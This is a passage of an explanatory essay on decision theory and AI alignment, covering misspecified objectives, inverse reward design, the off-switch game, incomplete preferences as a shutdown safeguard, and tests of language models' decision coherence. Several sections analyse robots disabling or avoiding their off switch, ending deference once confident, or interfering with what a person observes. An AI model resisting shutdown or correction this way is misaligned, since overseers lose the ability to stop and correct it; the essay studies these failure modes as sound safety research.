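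Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an optimiser converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute further to gain more of something its objective includes. The loss can be arbitrarily large if a neglected attribute can fall far enough and the feasible states above any given level of utility form a bounded set. Both results assume that all the attributes compete for the same resources. Making the robot faster doesn't require changing its colour, for example, if colour doesn't affect its speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can gain from such an optimiser if they revise its objective at regular intervals, as the service's designers could do when all four numbers reach 5.

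Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to very capable agents whose fixed reward depends only on outcomes. They contrast two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world, probably disastrously. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots. They argue that to prevent catastrophe, the written reward would have to contain impractically many bits of information about what people want. A set of human judgements can supply no more bits than it takes to store the set.

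They propose limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount, much as capping the delivery robot's speed at 5 makes it useful. The conclusion depends on assuming that perfect pursuit of an unrelated reward usually produces outcomes worth almost nothing, and that the agent is close to a perfect optimiser. It also applies only to a fixed reward, so it does not rule out a machine that keeps learning what people want.

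### An unknown objective

Russell (2022) proposes machines of this kind in *If We Succeed*. He states three principles for them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser that can never learn more about it. Suppose the robot's designers think a fall into the river is equally likely to be worth −20 or −60. With a 10 per cent chance that the bridge is weak, crossing is worth 7 in the first case and 3 in the second. The average is 5, the same as if a fall were worth −40 for certain, and the robot crosses because the long road is worth only 4. But if the robot can first ask which value is right, it will cross in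 the first case and take the road in the second, for an average of 5.5, half a point more than it gets without asking. As Russell notes, replacing an uncertain objective with its average is a mistake when the machine can still get evidence about the true one.

His formal model is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it as the person acts. Unlike an expert who is simply being watched, the person knows the robot is learning and may choose actions that teach it something.

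### Inverse reward design

A written reward function can be evidence too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her reward function works on test maps with dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never thought about. A robot that maximises the reward as written may drive straight through the lava.

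Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose a reward that leads to good behaviour on her test maps. If r is the reward she intended, the probability that she writes r′ is proportional to

exp(β × the expected value, under r, of the behaviour that r′ produces on the test maps)

where a larger β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from r′ to r. On maps without lava, a reward that heavily penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. What Alice wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about the value of lava stay as they were in its prior.

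Even with that uncertainty, the robot may still cross the lava. Suppose every step costs 1 point, the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes 8. If crossing lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, the direct route has an expected value of −4 and the detour −8, so a Bayesian robot takes the direct route. The worst case is −14 for the direct route and −8 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample rewards from its posterior and plan for the worst one.

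They tested this on small grid maps. The training maps had no lava, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no label for lava and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes misclassified lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. Planning with the classifier's labels also made it harder for the other robot to infer which rewards Alice might have intended.

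Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Without one, adding the same number to every outcome under one possible reward can change the choice, as the city's compensation did for the maximin robot at the bridge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each route with the robot's average behaviour on the training maps, and they think the right reference point will depend on the problem.

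The method can't infer a preference that no reward in its prior expresses. It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so the robot would still take the detour if the unfamiliar square were a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about such cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops a version that asks questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with a policy that avoids squares whose value is uncertain.

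### The off-switch game

A person can also correct a robot by switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that wants to serve a person would let her do so. Suppose the robot is considering a shortcut across a customer's lawn. There is a 60 per cent chance that she doesn't mind and the shortcut is worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she does mind and it is worth −10. The robot can cross at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it cross or switch it off.

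Crossing at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the customer always judges correctly, she lets the robot cross when the shortcut is worth 10 and stops it otherwise, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 points more than crossing at once. This gain is again the value of information, as in Good's theorem, except that the information comes from the customer's decision.

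If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e.

| Customer's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of crossing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

If the customer errs 40 per cent of the time, the robot no longer gains by waiting for the customer's decision. At 50 per cent, that decision is no more informative than a lightning strike that disables the robot half the time, so the robot has reason to protect itself from the customer as well as from lightning.

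More generally, let q be the robot's probability that the shortcut is good, and suppose q is at least 1/2. Waiting then beats crossing by 10(1 − q − e). Crossing would be wrong with probability 1 − q, so the robot waits only if the customer's error rate, e, is lower than that. When q is 1, the robot is indifferent if the customer never errs, and it crosses without asking if she ever does.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person allow an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). With a β of 5, she errs about 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake and about 45 per cent of the time when 1 point is. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

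σ² × S − |μ| × P(C)

where S measures how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions about beliefs and errors unrealistic and replaces them with arbitrary distributions. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

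Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one with too little confidence can't tell which action to propose, which matters more when it has more actions to choose from.

A robot with only the set {10, −10} behaves differently. Under maximin, it never crosses on its own, because the worst result is −10. Waiting for a perfect judge has a worst result of 0, the same as switching off, so the robot would switch off if waiting lost it 0.01 points. If the customer might err, the worst result of waiting is −10 and the robot switches off. Under minimax regret, the robot waits for a perfect judge, because waiting has no regret in either case, while crossing and switching off each have a largest regret of 10. Knowing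 a range for q can also give a maximin robot a reason to wait. If q is between 0.5 and 0.8, Γ-maximin gives waiting for a perfect judge a value of 5 and crossing a value of 0.

### When deference fails

The first objection is that the robot may have the wrong model of the person. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses after a bad move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Suppose none of the objectives the robot considers possible includes the flower beds on the lawn, and the shortcut is worth 8 or 10 under each of them. The robot is then certain that crossing is good. If the customer reaches for the switch, the robot must interpret this as a mistake, so it has reason to disable the switch. This is a failure of realizability, and it makes the robot stop deferring to the customer in just the case where the customer needs it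 to.

Russell answers that machines will need realistic models of how people think, including how they break large goals into smaller ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robot policies that work for a class of human behaviour. Either would help with errors that designers can anticipate, but designers who forgot to include the flower beds in the reward may well forget to include them in the prior.

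Another objection is that deference ends once the robot has learned enough, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the robot watches the customer for a month and becomes 95 per cent sure that she likes the shortcut. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth half a point less than crossing, so the robot crosses without giving her the chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

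A defender can reply that if the robot's 95 per cent confidence is justified, the customer is better off on average. The critic worries about the case where it isn't. An off switch mainly protects against errors that the designers did not foresee, and a robot that keeps the switch only because it is uncertain loses that protection when it becomes confident for a bad reason. Both sides can accept the mathematics, but they disagree about whether designers can make a machine's confidence reliable enough.

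The robot may never become fully confident about people's preferences, because those preferences change. Russell treats preference change as an open problem. It isn't clear whether a machine should serve a person's present preferences or her later ones, and a machine might gradually steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. When a machine affects several people, it also needs a way to weigh their preferences against each other.

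### Unequal information

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Andrew Garber and coauthors dropped this assumption in 2024, and found that even a robot serving a perfectly rational person sometimes does best to avoid the switch. For example, suppose only the robot can see the condition of the bridge, and only the customer knows whether her parcel is urgent. All four combinations are equally likely, and crossing has these values:

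| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge in good repair | 10 | 3 |
| Bridge worn | 3 | −10 |

If the robot always waits, a customer with an urgent parcel lets it cross, but one whose parcel is not urgent stops it, because as far as she can tell crossing is worth −3.5 on average. Always waiting is therefore worth (10 + 0 + 3 + 0)/4 = 3.25 on average. If the robot crosses at once when the bridge is in good repair and waits only when it is worn, the average is (10 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 4. The robot therefore serves the customer best by sometimes crossing without giving her a chance to stop it.

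If the robot could describe the bridge to her, waiting would be worth 4 as well. But Garber and coauthors found that limited communication can make a robot less deferential. Also in 2024, Scott Emmons and coauthors proved that the best policy in some assistance games requires the robot to interfere with what the person can observe, even if the person plays optimally. An observer could find it hard to tell such a robot from a deceptive one.

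Assistance games are also hard to solve computationally, because the robot has to plan while unsure which of many goals the person has. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and coauthors trained an assistant that reduced the number of actions people needed to build houses in the computer game Minecraft, in a version with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This suggests that the approach can work with a very large number of goals, although misunderstanding a person's goal does little harm in Minecraft.

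### Preferences with gaps

In an assistance game, the person has a complete reward function that the robot doesn't know. But the person may have no preference for the robot to discover. Suppose the first number in each pair below measures time saved for a customer, and the second measures peace and quiet for the neighbours.

- A = (10, 0), a fast and noisy delivery
- B = (0, 10), a slow and quiet delivery
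- A⁻ = (9, 0), a delivery as noisy as A and slightly slower

Someone may have no preference between A and B, or between A⁻ and B, even though A is better than A⁻. This differs from indifference, because if A and B were equally good, A⁻ would be worse than B. Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's comparison with a stick and a billiard ball. One can be longer or heavier than the other, but neither is simply greater.

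The economist Robert Aumann criticised the completeness axiom in 1962 and showed how to do without it. In his theorem, whenever a person prefers one option to another, a single utility function gives the preferred option the higher number. The function also assigns numbers to options the person hasn't ranked against each other, so it can't show which comparisons are missing. For instance, adding the two numbers in each pair puts B above A⁻, although the person has no such preference.

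Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions, U. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U such that

A is at least as good as B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in U

In the example, U can contain two functions, one that counts only time and one that counts only quiet. A is better than A⁻ because it scores higher on the first and the same on the second. The two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, so those options have no ranking. This resembles a credal set, with several utility functions in place of several probability distributions. But a robot that is unsure which utility function is right may be able to find out by asking, whereas in this example no single function is right.

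### The money pump

One argument against incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. An agent might prefer A to A⁻ but have no preference between B and either of them. If it starts with A, it may trade A for B and then B for A⁻, ending up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

In an example from Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with. The article concludes that an agent that never loses out this way must behave as if it gave each fruit a consistent relative value, and more generally as if it had a utility function.

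The argument is stronger against circular preferences than against gaps. Someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion wants to make every trade, and will even pay to trade. The agent with A merely doesn't object to the trades. If it tossed a coin at each offer, it would end up with A⁻ only a quarter of the time.

It can also avoid the loss altogether by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, a rule the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses in his reply to the argument. After exchanging A for B, the agent has turned down A, so it refuses A⁻. The agent needs to remember what it turned down, and two agents that both hold B may respond differently to the same offer if they have turned down different options. Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, objects that options an agent can no longer have should not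 affect its choice. As with Elga's bets, this objection has less force for a machine, because its designers can have it follow the rule.

John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a different difficulty in 2023. Suppose the robot is equally likely to receive either of two offers. The first would change its two numbers by −1 and +5, and the second by +5 and −1. Each offer makes one number worse, so the robot may refuse both. But a plan to accept whichever offer comes raises both numbers by 2 on average, so every utility function in U favours the plan. An agent that can commit in advance therefore has reason to adopt an exchange rate between time and quiet. After enough such commitments, it may behave almost as if its preferences were complete.

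### Gaps as a safety measure

Thornley proposes building agents that do not resist shutdown by leaving gaps in their preferences. Such an agent would have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Earlier attempts adjusted a complete utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Nate Soares and coauthors found in 2015 that this could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

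Suppose a robot delivers 4 parcels in two hours and 10 in five hours, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the staff will switch it off after two hours. Disabling the switch would guarantee the robot five hours, but would take enough time that it would deliver 9 parcels instead of 10.

| | Two-hour runs | Five-hour runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Disable the switch | None | 9 | 9 |

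A robot that maximises the expected number of parcels disables the switch. Thornley's robot compares the plans separately for each length of run. Disabling the switch makes five-hour runs worse, and the robot doesn't count having more five-hour runs as a gain, so it leaves the switch alone. It still prefers 10 parcels in five hours to 9, so it remains useful.

In 2024, Thornley and coauthors tested a way of training such agents in small grid worlds. They reduced the reward for any run length that the agent had often chosen before. The agents learned to choose run lengths at random and to collect coins effectively at each length. These agents were far simpler than one that understands what an off switch does.

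Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies here only in part. If the agent's utility functions disagree strongly enough about whether longer runs are better, it will not commit to a plan that makes long runs more likely overall, but it may still change when they happen. Suppose half the days are busy and half are quiet, and the staff need to stop the robot after two hours on busy days. If the robot complies, it delivers 4 parcels in each short run. On quiet days it runs for five hours but delivers only 5 parcels, all in the first two hours, because there are no more to deliver. If it blocked the switch on busy days and switched itself off early on quiet ones, it would deliver 10 parcels in each long run and 5 in each short one. Half of its runs would still be short, and it would deliver more in runs of both lengths, so comparing runs of the same length favours blocking the switch. The robot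 could do this only if it knew in advance when the staff would intervene, which a capable robot might.

An agent with no preference about the length of its runs also has no reason to keep its off switch working. If the switch broke by accident and repairing it took as long as delivering a parcel, Thornley's robot would leave it broken. The uncertain robot on the customer's lawn would give up to 4 points to have it repaired, but it would give less as it became surer of what she wanted.

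## What language models do with what they do not know

Designers gave the robots in the earlier examples their utilities and probabilities, but nobody specifies either for a language model. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, then adjust it so that people or automatic checks rate its answers highly. Nothing in this process requires the finished model to weigh outcomes by their probabilities. Researchers test how far it behaves as if it did by asking it many related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent.

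### Utilities inferred from choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and coauthors gave models pairs of short descriptions of outcomes and asked which of the two each model preferred. They put each question several times, with the options in both orders, and looked for utilities that would explain how often the model picked each option. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

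Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and coauthors found that more capable models behaved more like expected utility maximisers. Their preferences ran in circles less often, and the utilities of gambles came closer to the probability-weighted averages of the utilities of their prizes. The researchers estimated utilities from how often a model chose each option, so this agreement is an empirical result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of assigning utilities would have guaranteed it. Some of the inferred values were unwelcome. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others.

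Forcing a model to choose between two outcomes can make its preferences look complete when they are not. Suppose a model has no view about which outcome is better but leans slightly towards whichever description contains the word "community". It will choose the same outcome nearly every time, and a statistical model fitted to its choices will assign the two outcomes very different utilities. Reversing the order of the options corrects a bias towards the first option, but it does not correct a bias towards a word. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell similarly showed in 2025 that the values models appear to hold in surveys can change a great deal with the format of the questions.

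In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and let the models answer "Indifferent". To test completeness, they swapped the order of the two options and counted a changed answer as a violation. To test continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points and checked whether the model switched only once. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once.

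The written reasoning also shows that an answer may reveal little about a model's preferences. Asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned at length that it could not receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. Instructions can also change the apparent preferences. Without special instructions, Qwen3-4B took a gamble when its average payoff was higher than the certain sum and refused it otherwise. When told to act afraid, it almost never gambled. A utility function inferred from such answers therefore describes a model under a particular prompt, and may not describe it in another conversation.

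Greater capability does not always bring choices closer to expected utility. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to twelve models, the newest from about 2024. In one pair of questions, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both certain options leave $1,500, and both gambles leave $1,000 or $2,000. Most people still take the certain option in the first question and the gamble in the second.

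Across six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once and the newer, larger Claude 3 Opus gave it four times. Across ten questions about beliefs, newer models instead became more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power make them better at statistics. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational.

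### Stated probabilities and decisions

Researchers can also ask a model for a probability and compare it with what the model decides. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for medical diagnosis, using GPT-5 with two amounts of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. For each of 200 cases per task, a model gave the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

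The main test is whether the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the patient that matters to the decision. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of disease for every patient in two groups but diagnoses the disease only in the first group. If the disease is more common in that group, the model's decisions contain information missing from the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and task. On average, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6 per cent for the other models.

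This test needs no assumption about the model's utilities, because no sensible utility function would explain the extra information. But a model can fail it for innocent reasons. It may round 27 and 33 per cent to 30 and still treat the two patients differently. It may also assess the same patient separately in each conversation, and the second assessment then adds information even if each decision follows perfectly from its own assessment.

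Another test checked whether decisions moved consistently towards the diagnosis as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and the results for another six were compatible with this pattern. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly failed. The models did worse on the law of iterated expectation, applied here to the probability of a disease before and after learning another fact about the patient. Their errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor, even for models whose decisions followed their stated probabilities well.

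Bryan Wilder, a coauthor of that paper, reached a more favourable conclusion later the same year in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether patients should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the hidden werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each domain had 500 cases, and each case had 16 questions. Three asked for a probability in some form and 13 for a decision.

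Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The probability that the model acts, for example by ordering the test, is given by

logit P(act) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)), and a and b are constants estimated for each question, with b above 0. If a is 2.2 and b is 2, the model is equally likely to act or not when z is 0.25, and it acts more often as z rises. They estimated z for new cases from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

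For the most capable models, these predictions order cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of the z inferred from all the other answers, where predictive power means improvement over guessing. For example, if z orders 92 per cent of cases correctly, it beats guessing by 42 points, and a stated probability with nine-tenths of that power would order about 88 per cent correctly.

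A model can decide predictably and still break the rule it was given. Suppose a robot is told to cross any bridge with less than a 25 per cent chance of being weak, and no others. It states 10, 20 and 30 per cent for three bridges and crosses only the first. Its decisions are consistent with a limit of 15 per cent, but refusing the second bridge contradicts its instructions. Smolin and Wilder also compared the limits that models followed with the limits in their instructions. They expressed the same limit as a required probability, as how much worse one mistake is than another, and as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions in all three forms. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the limit was expressed as a bet.

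They also examined how much a belief depends on the particular run. For each case, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. This supports the innocent explanation of the diagnosis results, since a probability and a decision from separate conversations may rest on different reasoning.

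### Knowing about a wall and walking into it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs inside a model instead of relying on its statements. They had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. They trained simple classifiers to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key, from the model's internal activity. They also estimated from its moves how much it valued each situation, which they wrote as g. The belief-action gap is

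R = max over a of E[g(the state after a)] − E[g(the state after the actual move)]

where the averages use the beliefs that the classifiers read off. The gap is 0 if the model makes the best move by its own beliefs and values.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. But the classifiers identified its exact cell less often after reasoning, 13 per cent of the time instead of 35 per cent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought actions closer to beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and moved that way anyway.

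The sizes of these gaps are hard to interpret. The model could see the whole grid, so the uncertainty in its "beliefs" may come mostly from the classifiers. In new situations, the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice among four directions, so some of the gap may be error in g. Their experiment with the reasoning text is stronger evidence. When they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had put less than 70 per cent on the move it eventually made, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it had put at least 95 per cent on that move. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

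The three papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. A single probability stated by a model can predict most of its decisions and still leave out some information about the patient. Neither result shows that a model will use what it knows about a wall when it chooses a move. The models differ too, and in both studies of stated probabilities the stronger models were more coherent. GPT-5.6 Terra's good results on single decisions may not extend to long tasks, which Smolin and Wilder did not test.

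### Training models to decide coherently

Small models can improve if they practise the calculation. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, worked with six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, each with a yes-or-no question and the costs of two mistakes. In one example, a student has passed none of their courses. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Helping is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is above

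100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they gave in the same answers. Mentioning the costs also changed those probabilities, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond the normal variation between runs, although the costs were not evidence about the student.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before seeing any costs, and to take the action with the lower expected cost. Because they never showed the model what had happened to the student, the training could make its decisions consistent with its beliefs but not make those beliefs accurate. A model that wrongly gave this student a 5 per cent chance of dropping out would learn to withhold support consistently.

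The gains carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. For five of the six models, the error rate in subjects missing from the training was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar ones. Models had more trouble with an unfamiliar type of framing, such as bets or trades, if they had never seen any problem of that type. On such problems, models trained to give short answers still contradicted their own probabilities 16 to 43 per cent of the time.

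Training on written-out calculations produced the most coherent decisions. Three of the six models then had error rates below 2 per cent on familiar framings. But on unfamiliar classes of framing, three of the six did worse than they had before training when asked to reason step by step. They had probably learned to do the calculation more reliably than to recognise when a problem described in a new way required it.

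### Known and unknown urns

In tests from 2026, Tak and colleagues offered language models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in unknown proportions, which gave the models no basis for a probability. Drawing a red ball from either urn won a prize. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger tendency than people usually show. Qwen3-8B chose erratically. The version of Olmo 3 that answers without reasoning seemed to have no preference, but it was choosing largely by the order of the options.

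The test can't establish extreme ambiguity aversion, which is how Tak and colleagues describe this result. Only red wins, so an expected utility maximiser that assigns red a probability of 0.49 in the unknown urn should choose the known urn every time. One that assigns exactly 0.5 is indifferent and might break ties in favour of the known urn. The test needs a second question in which black wins, as in Ellsberg's experiment. Raising the prize for the unknown urn from $30 to $33 would also help, because a tie-breaker should then no longer affect the choice. The models were presumably also trained on many descriptions of Ellsberg's experiment, and may be repeating the answer described there as typical.

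Even so, the result contrasts with how Qwen3-4B treated known probabilities. With reasoning switched on, it valued gambles at close to their average payoff and showed little sign of weighting losses more heavily than gains. Someone who had tested it only on gambles with stated odds might have expected it to show no preference for one urn over another.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also used urns with different amounts of missing information, but he did not test for ambiguity aversion. He assumed that a model has some single set of probabilities and utilities, and measured how reliably it chooses the best option by them. If η(r) is the expected utility of option r, the probability of choosing it is proportional to

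exp(α · η(r))

When α is 0, the choice is random. If two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, an α of 20 means choosing the better one about 88 per cent of the time, and a very large α means choosing it almost always.

Helzner varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. If α measures what it should, it should fall as temperature rises. When GPT-4o decided which insurance claims to investigate, α fell by about 25 for each unit of temperature (90 per cent interval 7 to 52). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same task, the estimated fall was 3, with an interval from a fall of 43 to a rise of 31. Temperature may still have affected Claude, because the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more. Helzner found the effect in two of the four combinations of model and task.

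His method reveals little about what the models believed or wanted. In simulations, data of this kind determined α fairly well but left the probabilities and utilities very uncertain, because many combinations of the two explain the same choices. A high α therefore means that a model's choices fit some set of beliefs and values, whether or not those are sensible. A model strongly averse to ambiguity would violate the assumption behind α, so the urn results can't show whether a credal set would describe these models better than a single distribution.

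### When to answer "I don't know"

A model that lacks a fact can guess or decline to answer, and which is better depends on how people score the response. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and coauthors argue that the usual scoring encourages guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's confidence in an answer is c, guessing has an expected score of c, while declining scores 0. Guessing therefore maximises the expected score, even if the model is only 1 per cent sure.

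They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when c is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.6 expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and should say "I don't know". With a confidence of 0.8 it expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer.

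This is like the robot's choice between the bridge and the road, with "I don't know" as the safe option. The decision again depends on how the model represents its ignorance. If its confidence is a range from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected score of answering is between −0.6 and 0.6, so a model using Γ-maximin abstains, while one that uses the middle of the range, 0.75, is indifferent between answering and abstaining. A model that has only a set of possible answers and uses maximin answers only if it has ruled out every alternative.

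When OpenAI published the work, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three columns below give the percentages it reported, and the last two give what the models would have scored per 100 questions with and without the 3-point penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
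| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |

o4-mini does slightly better on the usual score, although it made almost three times as many errors as GPT-5-thinking-mini. With the penalty, GPT-5-thinking-mini does far better, but it would have scored higher still by never answering. Nobody had told either model about a penalty, so the last column doesn't show how well they would adjust to one.

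A stated threshold works only if a model can act on it. Smolin and Wilder tested nearly the same skill when they told models to act only above a given probability, and GPT-5.6 Terra followed such instructions much more closely than the weaker models did. The penalty also gives a model no reason to distinguish a confidence of 0.8 from one of 0.99 when t is 0.75, since it should answer in both cases. One can obtain the number itself by asking for a probability and penalising the squared error. A model with a confidence of 0.6 then expects a penalty of 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.40 if it reports 1, so it minimises its expected penalty by reporting its actual confidence. In the diagnosis tasks, mentioning a penalty of this kind changed the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 no more than repeating the question did, but it changed those from Llama 4 Scout considerably more.

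A model may also have a probability but lack the costs it needs to make a decision. In their training study, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the problems with an unrelated sentence of the same length. The correct response was to state a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. When asked for short answers, the untrained models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Training raised this to 85 per cent for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93 per cent for the others.

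The same models still made the wrong decision in 12 to 27 per cent of the problems where nothing was missing. The best arrangement used one trained model to check for missing costs and passed complete problems to another trained only on the calculation. For five of the six pairs, this gave the right response 88 to 99 per cent of the time.

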